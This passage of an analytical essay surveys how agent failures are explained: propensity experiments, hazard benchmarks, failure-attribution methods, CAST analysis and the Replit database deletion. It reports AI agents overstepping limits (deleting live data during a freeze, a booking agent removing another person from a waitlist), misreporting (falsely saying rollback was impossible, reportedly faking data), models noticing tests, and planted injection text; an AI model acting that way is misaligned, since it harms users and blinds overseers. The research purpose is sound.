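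Four factors had the largest effects: a stated goal, a goal conflict, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about independence. Stated goals and goal conflicts increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92 per cent of the cases where they had a clear effect on a given model and environment. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not carefully calculating consequences. However, the hints about this were often subtle, and the models may have missed them.

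Järviniemi and colleagues also estimated how much of the explained variation came from the strategic factors. The answer could depend on which group of factors was added to the equation first, much as the order of testing changed the result for the leaked file. They therefore averaged the improvement from adding the strategic factors first and from adding them last. The strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation, and for between 30 and 70 per cent in most of the 17 models with enough data.

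Part of the result comes from one environment, in which a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The researchers counted failure to send it as unsanctioned. When there was a goal conflict, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending it, which may be ordinary caution. After the researchers excluded this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts became much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

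The way researchers build such environments can also bias the results. Early versions produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so the team revised them until it appeared. If they had tuned a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaved, and then removed the threat, the misbehaviour would probably have become rarer even if the threat hadn't caused it, because the tuning would have selected an unusually bad case. To reduce this risk, they tested each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. The environments still provoke bad behaviour unusually often, and some models identified the scenario as a possible test, so the rates don't carry over directly to ordinary use.

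### The same task in a matched world

Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, used a tighter comparison. They took tasks from a simulation of nine everyday apps and built several versions of each. All versions of a task share the same instruction and the same correct end state. The clean version is called the twin. Other versions add one of four hazards, and a final version, the compound, adds every hazard that fits the task:

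- somebody other than the user asks for a change to the task;
- text planted in a record asks for an unrelated action;
- a message invites the agent to make changes in an app that the task doesn't require;
- an attempted change returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it went through.

In one task, the user wants to set a new password, which they have already chosen, for a payment app. The first hazard is an email from a friend suggesting a different password. With the fourth, an agent that repeats a payment without checking could pay twice.

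The researchers made sure that an agent that did nothing would fail in every version, so a planted record couldn't complete the task by accident. In most scenarios they also added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages, and added the same sentence to the twin. The difference between two versions should therefore come from the hazard, apart from chance variation between runs.

Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5 per cent in the twin to 31.3 per cent in the compound. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6 to 56.0 per cent. When the only hazard was requests from someone other than the user, the strongest group of models lost 55 per cent of the passes it had in the twin. For the weakest group, the unclear error caused the largest loss of any single hazard, at 34 per cent. For 12 of the 13 models that had four attempts, the best of four in the compound was still worse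 than one attempt in the twin.

Lia and Roy Dipta also have a rule for attributing particular kinds of failure, such as an irreversible action outside the task. If a failure appears in the compound and in exactly one single-hazard version, they attribute it to that hazard. If it appears in no single-hazard version, they call it an interaction. If it appears in several, they attribute it to no single hazard. Under this rule, with the permissive settings held fixed, they would attribute the leaked file to neither the document nor the note, since each is enough by itself. The rule compares one attempt in each version, so chance variation in a single run could change the attribution.

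### Replaying a recorded episode

All these experiments compare many runs. An investigator who has a single incident to explain may prefer counterfactual replay, in which she changes one thing and reruns the recorded episode from a chosen point. Before the rerun, she has to restore everything else to its state at that point.

| What to restore | What can go wrong in the office case |
|---|---|
| Model version | An updated model ignores the planted instruction |
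| Context | The model gets a shortened or reordered version of what it read |
| Memory | The assistant has since deleted or rewritten its note |
| Files | Somebody has already cleaned the document |
| Tool responses | A search returns different results today |
| Random seed | The model makes different random choices between possible words |

A replay also needs the right version and settings of the harness. Wang and colleagues used an agent to revise their harness, and they warn that updates to the coding tool behind that agent can change how it manages context and uses tools. The records their method requires are a good guide to what a replay needs. They link the exact input the model received, and its source, to the model's reply, the harness's processing of that reply, the action submitted and the response.

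Even a restored seed may not reproduce a run, because the hardware that runs large models can introduce small variations. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as unavoidable, and ran each of a sample of their settings 30 times to estimate how often the behaviour occurred. An investigator should likewise rerun the episode repeatedly before changing anything. If the file leaks in only six runs out of ten, a single replay has a 40 per cent chance of showing no leak even if her change did nothing.

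A more serious difficulty arises when the changed agent does something new. Gao and colleagues describe an environment with two functions. If s is the state of the environment, which in their case is a company's whole database, and the agent takes action a, then

next state = T(s, a)

observation = Ω(s, a)

A recording contains Ω(s, a) for the action a that the original agent took. If the changed agent takes action b, the correct response is Ω(s, b), which the recording doesn't contain. Suppose the investigator substitutes a more cautious model, which asks an employee whether the outsider should have the file. The recording has only the mail server's confirmation that the message went out. If she replays it, the assistant will receive confirmation of an email it never sent, and its later actions will depend on that false observation. The later recorded responses may be wrong too, because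 the next state is now T(s, b).

She can use recorded observations safely up to the first action that differs. From there she needs a working copy of the environment, restored to that moment, so that the tools can respond to whatever the agent does. The copy must include hidden state, since a tool's response may omit some of what the action changed. If the agent contacts a person, she must either ask that person to act the part or simulate a reply, and the result then depends partly on the simulation. Some replays need no new observations, such as one where the only change is that a reviewer refuses the email and the run ends there.

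Deciding what to save is also difficult. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, point out that browsers and command terminals return text without marking which details make up the state. Two histories may be equivalent for an agent writing a summary but different for one completing a purchase. A log condensed for one purpose may therefore lack details needed in a later investigation. To make progress easier to check, the researchers' agents write down what should be true after each action and compare it with what they observe. This improved performance on five benchmarks. The researchers argue that the resulting records also permit later mathematical analysis, but say they have not applied such analysis.

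### What a missing check leaves unexplained

Suppose the investigator replays the leak with approval turned on, and the reviewer stops the email. The investigator has then shown that the missing check permitted the harm, but not why the model tried to send the file. The model proposes the same email with or without the check, which only determines whether the email is sent.

The surroundings can't fully explain the behaviour either, because different models behave very differently in the same surroundings. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' workplace email environments, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the unsanctioned action in 92 per cent of runs, while GPT-5 never took it in 793 runs. The researchers drew the factors from the same distributions for both models. They also say that their method measures behaviour and gives no direct evidence about a model's motives. In the chip-purchase case, a model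 would get the same score whether it withheld the email out of worry for the company or to protect itself.

Defenders of the wider boundary can reply that prevention may not require this knowledge. Wang and colleagues describe a household simulation in which an agent had to cool a mug but cooled a cup instead. The harness had put the correct rule in the prompt, but the model ignored it. The same thing happened in nine of the 13 failures examined by their development agent, an AI system that revises the harness. The development agent did not need to know why the model ignored the rule to turn it into a check that rejected the wrong object and explained the rejection to the model. After further revision, a set of such checks raised the number of completed tasks from 21 to 31 out of 32 in each of two trials.

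This reply is convincing for a known error with an observable sign, but somebody has to anticipate what the check should allow. The first version of the mug rule also stopped the agent from picking up a lamp that it needed as a tool. A corrected version raised completions from 85 to 98 out of 120, but 17 tasks that had succeeded before now failed, mostly because the agent took actions that the checks didn't yet cover. Understanding why a model makes an error could help a developer predict where else the error will appear.

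Some harms also come from failing to act. An assistant may fail to pass on a warning, or a security analyst may fail to report an incident, and several environments in *Propensity Inference* test for this. An approval layer that examines proposed actions can't catch these failures, because no action is proposed. The developer could have a second system read the same messages and look for omissions, but if that system runs on the same model, it may share the tendency that caused the first one to stay silent.

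## The view that one agent's decisive step explains the failure

An engineer examining the record of one failed run may hope for a narrower explanation than the whole harness. If several agents took part, she will probably look first for the agent that went wrong and the step at which it erred. Researchers call this "failure attribution" and mostly study it in multi-agent systems, where language-model agents with different roles, such as a planner, a web searcher and a checker, take turns on a shared task. Agent-level attribution identifies the agent, and step-level attribution identifies the exact turn.

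The case for such a narrow boundary is practical. A step has a recorded input, a recorded output and one agent that produced it. An engineer can inspect what the agent received, replay the run from that point with a better output, and repair the agent's prompt or tools. An explanation that covers the whole harness gives her many more things to try. She can also count decisive steps across many failures, and if a web-search agent took most of them, she knows which agent to rebuild.

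### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step by what would happen if someone corrected it. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. For the agent i that acts at step t, they keep everything before t, replace the action with a correct one and adjust the later actions to fit. This gives a new run, τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The step is a decisive error if

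Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

Several steps in one run may pass this test, and Zhang and colleagues then choose the earliest. Their definition is an earliest-repair rule.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return. Let τ≤t be the run up to and including step t, and let τ′ be a feasible continuation, meaning a way the system could go on from there. With Z as before, the decisive step is

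t* = min { t : Z(τ≤t followed by τ′) = 1 for every feasible τ′ }

In words, t* is the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

The two rules can disagree about a very ordinary mistake. Suppose an office uses five agents to pay a supplier's invoice:

1. The planner divides up the work.
2. The records agent copies the supplier's account number from the invoice and saves a wrong one.
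3. The drafting agent prepares a payment to the saved number.
4. The checker, whose job is to compare the draft with the invoice, approves it.
5. The payment agent sends the money, and nobody can get it back.

The payment agent could also see the invoice and could have held the payment.

The money reaches the supplier if the number is correct at step 2. It also reaches the supplier if the checker catches the error at step 4, or the payment agent catches it at step 5, and someone then corrects the number. All three steps therefore pass the earliest-repair test, and the rule picks the earliest, step 2. The no-return rule picks step 5 because it is the first step after which every continuation fails. After step 2, the checker might still notice the error, and after step 4, the payment agent might.

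Chen and colleagues also explain their rule in words, which gives yet another answer. When a checker misses an earlier mistake it was supposed to catch, they attribute the failure to the checker's step, here step 4. Their formula gives the same answer only if nothing after the check could correct the payment, for instance because the payment agent is a script that sends whatever the checker approves. The answer depends on which continuations count as feasible, which the formula doesn't specify. Language models choose their words partly at random, so almost any continuation has some small chance of happening.

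| Rule | Step | Likely repair | Who would make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest repair | 2 | Make the records agent copy numbers reliably | The developer of that agent |
| Missed check | 4 | Make the checker compare every digit with the invoice | Whoever runs the review procedure |
| No return | 5 | Hold payments to new accounts for a day | The administrator of the payment tool |

Any of these repairs could have protected this payment, but they would prevent different failures in future. A hold on new accounts would also help catch a forged invoice, which the records agent might copy without error. A better records agent would help everyone else who uses the saved number. The rule for naming the decisive step therefore also influences who is asked to make the repair.

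Both rules give strange answers in some cases. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions change "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this corrects every later mistake too, so a harmless slip by the planner at step 1 could count as decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by correcting one step and letting the rest of the run unfold from it. But this rule can miss a step when another would have caused the same failure. In the leaked file, correcting only the step that read the document, or only the step that loaded the note, would not have stopped the leak. Neither therefore counts as decisive, and the rule instead selects the later step at which the assistant sent the email.

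The no-return rule gives the wrong result when a task was impossible from the start, for example because the only website with the answer was down. Every continuation after step 1 fails, so the rule attributes the failure to whichever agent acted first, even though no agent could have prevented it.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues released the Who&When benchmark in 2025 to test whether language models can do this work. It has 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems, on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. For 126 of the logs, a program assembled a team of agents to suit the question, and these runs last at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and run to as many as 130 steps. Three experts labelled each log with one agent, one step and a reason. The labelling took about 84 hours, or nearly half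 an hour per log.

The researchers then gave the logs to a language model, mainly GPT-4o, in three ways. In the whole-log method, the model reads everything at once and names the agent and step. In the step-by-step method, it reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it judges to be wrong. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, and over runs with and without the correct answer to the original question.

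| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents, but the model then identified the decisive step less accurately than random guessing would. For the longest logs, step-level accuracy was close to zero with every method. The results were more useful in aggregate, since all three methods correctly identified the web browser as the Magentic-One agent that made decisive errors most often. That might be enough for an engineer choosing which agent to improve, but someone investigating a single incident would need more.

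### How far the figures have moved

Progress is easiest to judge on the original logs. Liao and colleagues tested EMFA on Who&When with GPT-4o, without giving it the correct answers. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by a separate team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, introduces DuoTrace, a filter that selects suspicious steps for another method to judge. DuoTrace did best with the CORRECT method, running on a newer model, Qwen3.5-plus. The first row below gives the best result in each column from the three 2025 methods, also without the correct answers.

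| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Automatic: agent | Automatic: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2025 methods | 53.4% | 8.8% | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT | 72.4% | 31.0% | 72.2% | 58.7% |

This is a large improvement, and EMFA achieved it with the same model that the 2025 study used, but the best of these methods still misses the step in about two-thirds of the long logs. EMFA's lead over the previous best step-level result on the hand-built system is 3.45 percentage points, or two logs out of 58, so small differences between the newest methods mean little. The DuoTrace comparison also includes FAMAS, an earlier method that reruns the failed task repeatedly and compares the runs. FAMAS found the right step in 41.4 per cent of the hand-built system's logs, more than either newer method, but Liao and colleagues excluded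 it from their comparison because it needs the correct answer.

Higher figures come from new test sets, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 3,208 runs from the TracerTraj collection and tested it on another 790. It identified the right agent in 81.0 per cent of the test runs and the right step in 63.3 per cent. On Who&When, without further training, it scored 45.7 per cent for agents and 20.1 per cent for steps, so much of what it had learned was specific to TracerTraj. Its predictions still helped a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose step-level accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3 to 43.5 per cent when Jiang and colleagues added them to its input.

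Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three systems, to fill a gap in Who&When, whose logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received, such as its instructions and the messages visible to it. They judged that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases can't be attributed reliably from outputs alone. Given full records and the correct answers, the best of their methods that only read the log found the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. When they hid the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to about 54 and 17 per cent. In the payment example, an output-only log couldn't show whether the records agent misread a clear invoice or received a garbled scan, and the two faults would need different repairs.

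### When several steps matter

Early mistakes are especially hard to find. In TraceElephant's runs of Magentic-One, step-level accuracy was 52 per cent when the decisive step came in the last third of the run and 8 per cent when it came in the first third. A bad plan may not cause a visible error until much later, and by then several other agents have acted on it.

EMFA deals with this by modelling how an error spreads. It starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the steps whose information fed into it. It then works forwards, marking where a mistake entered, who passed it on or changed it, and whether anyone corrected it. In the payment example, the records agent would be the source of the wrong number and the drafting agent a carrier. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same thing without progress, since a loop may have no single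 false statement to trace. Each of the two searches proposes at most two steps, and a language model then judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

Both searches improve accuracy. Without the search for loops, step-level accuracy on the automatically assembled teams fell from 50.0 to 33.3 per cent, and without the tracing of errors it fell to 13.5 per cent. Some of EMFA's accuracy may come from its built-in conventions about responsibility, such as whether to blame the author of a bad plan or the agent that carried it out. These conventions help when they match those of the people who labelled the logs, but another organisation could reasonably choose different ones.

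DuoTrace approaches cascades by learning what successful runs look like. It gives each step in a failed run a number u for how far it departs from the learned pattern, relative to the rest of that run, and ranks the steps by

R = u + α · max(0, u − u_parent)

Here u_parent is the value for the step that called this one, and α sets the weight given to a sudden rise. A step that is much stranger than its parent moves up the ranking, because the trouble may have started there. DuoTrace keeps the top fifth of steps, with their parents and direct children, and passes them to a judge. The labelled step was in that top fifth for 91.4 per cent of the hand-built system's logs and 98.4 per cent of the others. The paper states that these scores measure strangeness and don't establish causal responsibility. A step that causes a failure may not look strange, for example if it enters a wrong account number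 with the right number of digits.

These methods still identify only one agent and one step. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, notes that they can be extended to identify several agents, several steps or a causal chain. The instructions in *VerifyMAS* (2026) let the judge name more than one agent, but exclude an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless its own action contributed. By that standard, the records agent and the checker would both be responsible for the lost payment, but the drafting agent would not. The payment agent's responsibility is debatable, because it followed an approval but could have looked at the invoice.

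People who read the same log also disagree about which step caused the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark for which three experts independently marked every step of 289 logs. For each step they blamed, the experts gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. They differed on the failure-inducing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases, often because they had different ideas of a good strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an agent that starts by writing code. The benchmark keeps these differences and ranks each step by the share of experts who blamed it. That share measures how far the experts agree, not how responsible the step was for the failure.

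In and colleagues conclude from this that earlier work underestimated language models, because a benchmark that permits only one answer counts reasonable alternatives as wrong. This probably did lower the scores, but it can't fully explain them, because EMFA raised accuracy on the old single labels without changing the model, and Chen and colleagues raised it by supplying missing inputs.

### Harm in a run that succeeds

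All these benchmarks start from a failed task, usually one where the system gave a wrong answer or its code didn't pass a test. But an investigator of harm may also need to explain runs where the task succeeded. Suppose the payment agents send the right amount to the right supplier, but one of them emails the supplier's bank details to the whole company. The task has succeeded, so Z(τ) = 0, and the failure attribution formula in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* gives the empty set, meaning no agent and no step. Gao and colleagues' agents for company software likewise completed some tasks while breaking policy.

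The definitions can be adapted by replacing Z with H, where H(τ) is 1 if the run injures someone and 0 if it doesn't. The decisive step is then the earliest one whose correction prevents the injury, or the earliest after which every feasible continuation includes it. Judging H is difficult because harm has no answer key like those in question-answering benchmarks, and people may disagree about whether it occurred. Correcting a step must also mean more than preventing the harm, because the planner could prevent nearly any harm by refusing to start, and the earliest-repair rule would then nearly always pick step 1. The corrected run must still do the legitimate part of the job.

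The accuracy figures above do not measure how well these methods would find the source of a harm. Some of the techniques should carry over, such as tracing a wrong number back through a log. However, methods like EMFA, which compare a run with its task's requirements, find no error when the run meets those requirements but hurts somebody in the process.

### Did anyone test the labels?

The formal definitions require interventions, but annotators labelled Who&When mostly by reading the logs. Under their guidelines, they had to choose the one agent that made the most serious mistake, even if no agent had made an obvious one. Each annotator was uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of their cases, which the group then discussed until it reached a consensus. Nobody reran the 184 logged runs with the labelled step corrected to check whether the task would have succeeded.

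The TraceElephant labels also come from experts reading the records. In the first round, the experts' agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This is respectable, but three experts can agree on a step even if correcting it would not have changed the outcome. The accuracy figures for both benchmarks therefore measure how often a method agrees with experts, which may differ from how often it finds the cause. TracerTraj is a partial exception, because its labels come from replaying runs with changes and from planting faults. However, In and colleagues question how reliable such automated labels are, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

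EMFA's last stage is called "counterfactual verification", but it is also a judgement by a language model, and Liao and colleagues say they don't rerun anything. Chen and colleagues did use replay in one of their methods. It picks up to three suspect steps, reruns the system to each one, and changes the input so that the agent should avoid the suspected mistake. It then checks whether the run improves over the next three steps. This raised step-level accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent and agent-level accuracy by less than one percentage point.

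A three-step window can show that a correction helped locally, but not that it would have turned failure into success, which is what the earliest-repair rule requires. Chen and colleagues chose the short window partly because longer replays pick up more random variation, and partly because they found that many failures came from the design of the system as a whole, so correcting the suspected step might still not have saved the task. The second reason is harder to reconcile with the view that a single step explains the failure.

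## The view that the explanation must include the organisation

Chen and colleagues suspect that a failure may come from the design of a whole system rather than any one step, an idea familiar in safety engineering. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. The computer followed this rule when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. By coincidence, the reactor already contained catalyst and the computer had only just begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

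Every part worked as specified, including the software, so an engineer who checked each part would have found nothing to repair. Leveson, who works at MIT, argues that safety depends on how parts interact, and that a component that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when nothing adequately enforces the limits on those interactions, which she calls safety constraints. Managers, procedures and regulators enforce many of these constraints, so the system under investigation has to include those people and rules.

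### Control structures

STAMP represents an organisation and its technology as a set of connected loops, called a control structure. Each loop has a controller, which may be a person, a program or a management team. The controller issues control actions to the process below it and receives feedback about what happened. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. If that picture is wrong, even a careful controller can cause an accident.

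Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, illustrates this with the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and the procedure required them to warm it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Their control action was to adjust the heat. Their feedback was poor, because the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hot spots and the display didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. Their process model included the belief, shared by the plant's designers, that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat.

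The operators were part of a larger loop. Management was supposed to train them and give them sound instructions, and Dutch regulators were supposed to check that management did so. Scientists had originally shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the test.

Leveson sorts causes into three levels. The lowest covers the events, such as the runaway reaction. The middle level covers the conditions that led directly to them, such as the missing sensors. The highest covers the weak controls that allowed those conditions, such as the failure to retest a changed material. Causes at the highest level contribute to many accidents, so she expects repairs there to prevent the most harm. Defenders of a boundary inside the model argue similarly that one repair to the weights reaches every product.

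### CAST and the search for a root cause

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating an accident with this model. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, gives a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. Identify the hazard and the safety constraint that the accident violated.
2. Describe the physical events, including any failures and unsafe interactions.
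3. Add the controller that acted directly on the process. Record its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its process model, and the context that made its actions seem sensible.
4. Add other controllers as needed to explain the inadequate controls already found, and record the same things for each.

Investigators who look for a root cause try to trace an accident back to one event or condition. Leveson objects that the answer depends on where they stop. In 1995, an American Airlines jet was approaching Cali, Colombia, when a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. In the computer, "R" stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the mistake, including that the crew did not verify the entry, the printed chart used "R" for Rozo, the airline had not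 warned its pilots about duplicate names, and no worldwide standard governed navigation databases. She argues that each one fully explains the sequence of events, so the choice of a single cause may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

An investigator looking for someone to blame will probably stop at the pilot. Leveson notes that operators almost never follow written procedures exactly, because they have to work efficiently and under time pressure. It is therefore easy, after an accident, to find somebody who broke a rule, even if people break the same rule every day without harm.

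A weakness of CAST is that its conclusions usually rest on interviews and documents. Investigators do not test them by running the plant again with better management. Leveson says that we can only guess at some of the reasons for Moerdijk's weak management controls, because the original investigators did not ask the designers and managers why they made their decisions.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a business application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software in response to plain-language requests. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

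The freeze was only a written instruction. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin shared screenshots in which the agent admitted disregarding a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". In its own account, SaaStr, the company Lemkin founded, counted eleven warnings in capital letters and described the agent's direct access to live data during development as the biggest problem. SaaStr also asked whether it was partly at fault for never imagining that a single database served both development and live use. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted live data and that this should never have been possible.

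In a CAST analysis, the hazard is that development work destroys live data. The constraint is that development work must not change live data without a person's approval. The database carried out a valid command, so it did not malfunction. The table applies the remaining steps to the public accounts.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Flaw in its process model | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent | Ran destructive commands during the freeze | Its output said that recovery was impossible | It had direct access to live data |
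| Lemkin | Relied on written instructions to protect live data | He did not know that one database served both purposes | The agent reported on its own work |
| Replit | Let the agent reach live data during development | Its staff's beliefs at the time are not public | A shared database made changes simpler |

The last entry comes from Thom, in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, the company's later engineering account.

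Lemkin's freeze was a control action that nothing enforced, so the agent could ignore it, just as the agent in Wang and colleagues' household simulation ignored a correct rule in its prompt. His feedback was also unreliable, because he relied on the agent he was supervising to report the damage it had done. It told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. In a later post, which LatestLY reproduces, he said the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reverses database changes, so he had a better source of feedback than the agent.

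Replit's changes addressed several of these weaknesses. Fortune (2025) lists automatic separation of development and live databases, improved rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the user can talk to the agent without risking the code. The first change blocks the agent's usual route to live data, and the planning mode lets the user impose a freeze through a setting. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* adds that the company improved the agent's ability to consult documentation, which should make its statements about recovery more accurate. Replit could make all these changes without finding out why the model issued the destructive command.

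Accounts differ on several other points. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, credits Replit with the recovery. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident database, describes the data loss as permanent, which contradicts Lemkin's post about the rollback. The entry, whose text is labelled as AI-generated, also says that the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion, whereas TechSpot reports that the fake data came before the deletion.

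The agent's motive is the least certain part of the story. Tom's Hardware explains that the word "panicked", which many reports repeat, comes from the agent's own answer when Lemkin asked what had happened. A language model can write a plausible explanation of an action even if the explanation is false.

### The records an investigator would need

An investigator with the full logs could settle some of these disputes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework that links possible causes of an incident to the records needed to test them. They divide the causes into three groups. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across uses, such as its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding (their word for much of what the harness does). Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as the task, the tools and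 the available information. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. They use this term only to classify behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

| Group | Possible factor in the Replit case | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The harness passed on a destructive command during a freeze | Logs from each part of the harness, the exact version and recent changes |
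| Contextual factors | The agent's tools could reach live data | Permissions, and the state of the database before, during and after |
| Cognitive errors | The agent took empty query results as a reason to act | What the model received, its written reasoning and its commands |

SaaStr's account suggests the third factor, but it can't show on its own whether the empty results prompted the deletion. The model's written reasoning would help, though Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

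They recommend that developers store the complete inputs and outputs of every component for an initial period, and keep them longer if an investigation requires it. Developers could redact the logs in reports to others, because the full logs may include private information. To replay an incident, investigators may also need access to the model itself. These requirements conflict with existing privacy practices. When the researchers wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

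Public incident databases can't fill the gap, because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions. The OECD entry on Replit shows how an error can enter such a database and remain there.

Although the framework draws on Leveson's work, its boundary is narrower than CAST's. An analyst using it would record that the agent could reach live data, but would have no separate category for the deadlines, budgets or management decisions that led Replit to set it up that way. With CAST, the analyst would treat the setup as a control action by Replit and ask why it seemed reasonable to the people who chose it.

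### A system inside another system

The line between a system and its context is also hard to fix. Ezell and colleagues say it can blur, and advise analysts to place a factor on whichever side best helps them find a correction. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, go further and decline to prescribe a fixed boundary. Their scheme for assuring AI systems, or gathering evidence that they are safe, can apply to a model alone or to an agent with its own harness. Engineers surround that system with checks, monitoring and limits on its tools. The combination can then become one component of a larger system, which needs its own assurance.

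Lu and Bengio take one of their cases from ABC News. An Australian asked a personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking service didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front. Lu and Bengio list this as a model-level failure, because the agent pursued its goal in an unacceptable way, and as a system-level failure, because the service accepted the request. They apply the same two levels to the Hugging Face intrusion, where they include OpenAI's slow response to early warnings. Each level marks the main location of a failure and doesn't exclude causes elsewhere.

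In the Replit case, the model is a component of the agent, the agent is a component of Replit's platform, and the platform is a component of any business that builds on it. The business doesn't need to understand the agent if it can rely on the platform to keep development work away from live data. But it can rely on this only in the arrangement Replit tested. Replit warns in its current documentation that an app may use a different database if the user has added a connection to one. A user who connects live data this way has built a new system, and the platform's separation of its own databases may no longer protect that data. Leveson's point about components applies to the platform too, since the same platform can be safe in one business and dangerous in another.

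### Where to stop

If the boundary can always move outwards, the explanation can become too general to be useful. Replit's decisions may have reflected competition from other companies, pressure from investors and customers' enthusiasm for building software without programmers. An investigator who included all of these would have an explanation that fits almost any accident in the industry and gives nobody in particular a reason to change anything. Leveson's systemic causes are open to the same objection. Overconfidence and production pressure are common in organisations that have never had a serious accident, so finding them after one doesn't show that they caused it. Her criticism of root causes also applies to CAST, because a CAST investigator has to stop somewhere too.

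In the fourth step of CAST, analysts add a controller only if it helps explain an inadequate control they have already found. This keeps out irrelevant parties but doesn't end the search, because each new controller has inadequate controls of its own that also need explaining.

A supporter of the wider boundary can add a stopping rule, which leaves out any controller that had no feasible action that would have changed the outcome. Let F(c) be the set of actions that were feasible for controller c at the time. Let H(c, a) be 1 if the harm still happens when c takes action a, and 0 if it doesn't, with the other controllers responding as they would have done. The rule is:

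include c if H(c, a) = 0 for at least one action a in F(c)

Replit meets this test. Separate databases would have kept the agent's command away from the live data, and Masad said within two days of Lemkin's post that the company had started to introduce them, which is good evidence that the change had been feasible earlier. A rival company whose products encouraged Replit to move quickly would fail the test, unless someone could name an action by the rival that would have saved the database. The rule therefore answers the objection that a wide boundary doesn't single anything out.

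Investigators must still use a good deal of judgement, starting with what "feasible" means. Lemkin could have connected a separate database from another supplier, as at least one Replit user had done by January 2025. But he would have had reason to do so only if he had known that his development work and live data shared a database. He is inside the boundary if "feasible" means physically possible, but may be outside it if the word means reasonable given what he knew. On the second reading, the investigator also has to decide how much he should have known.

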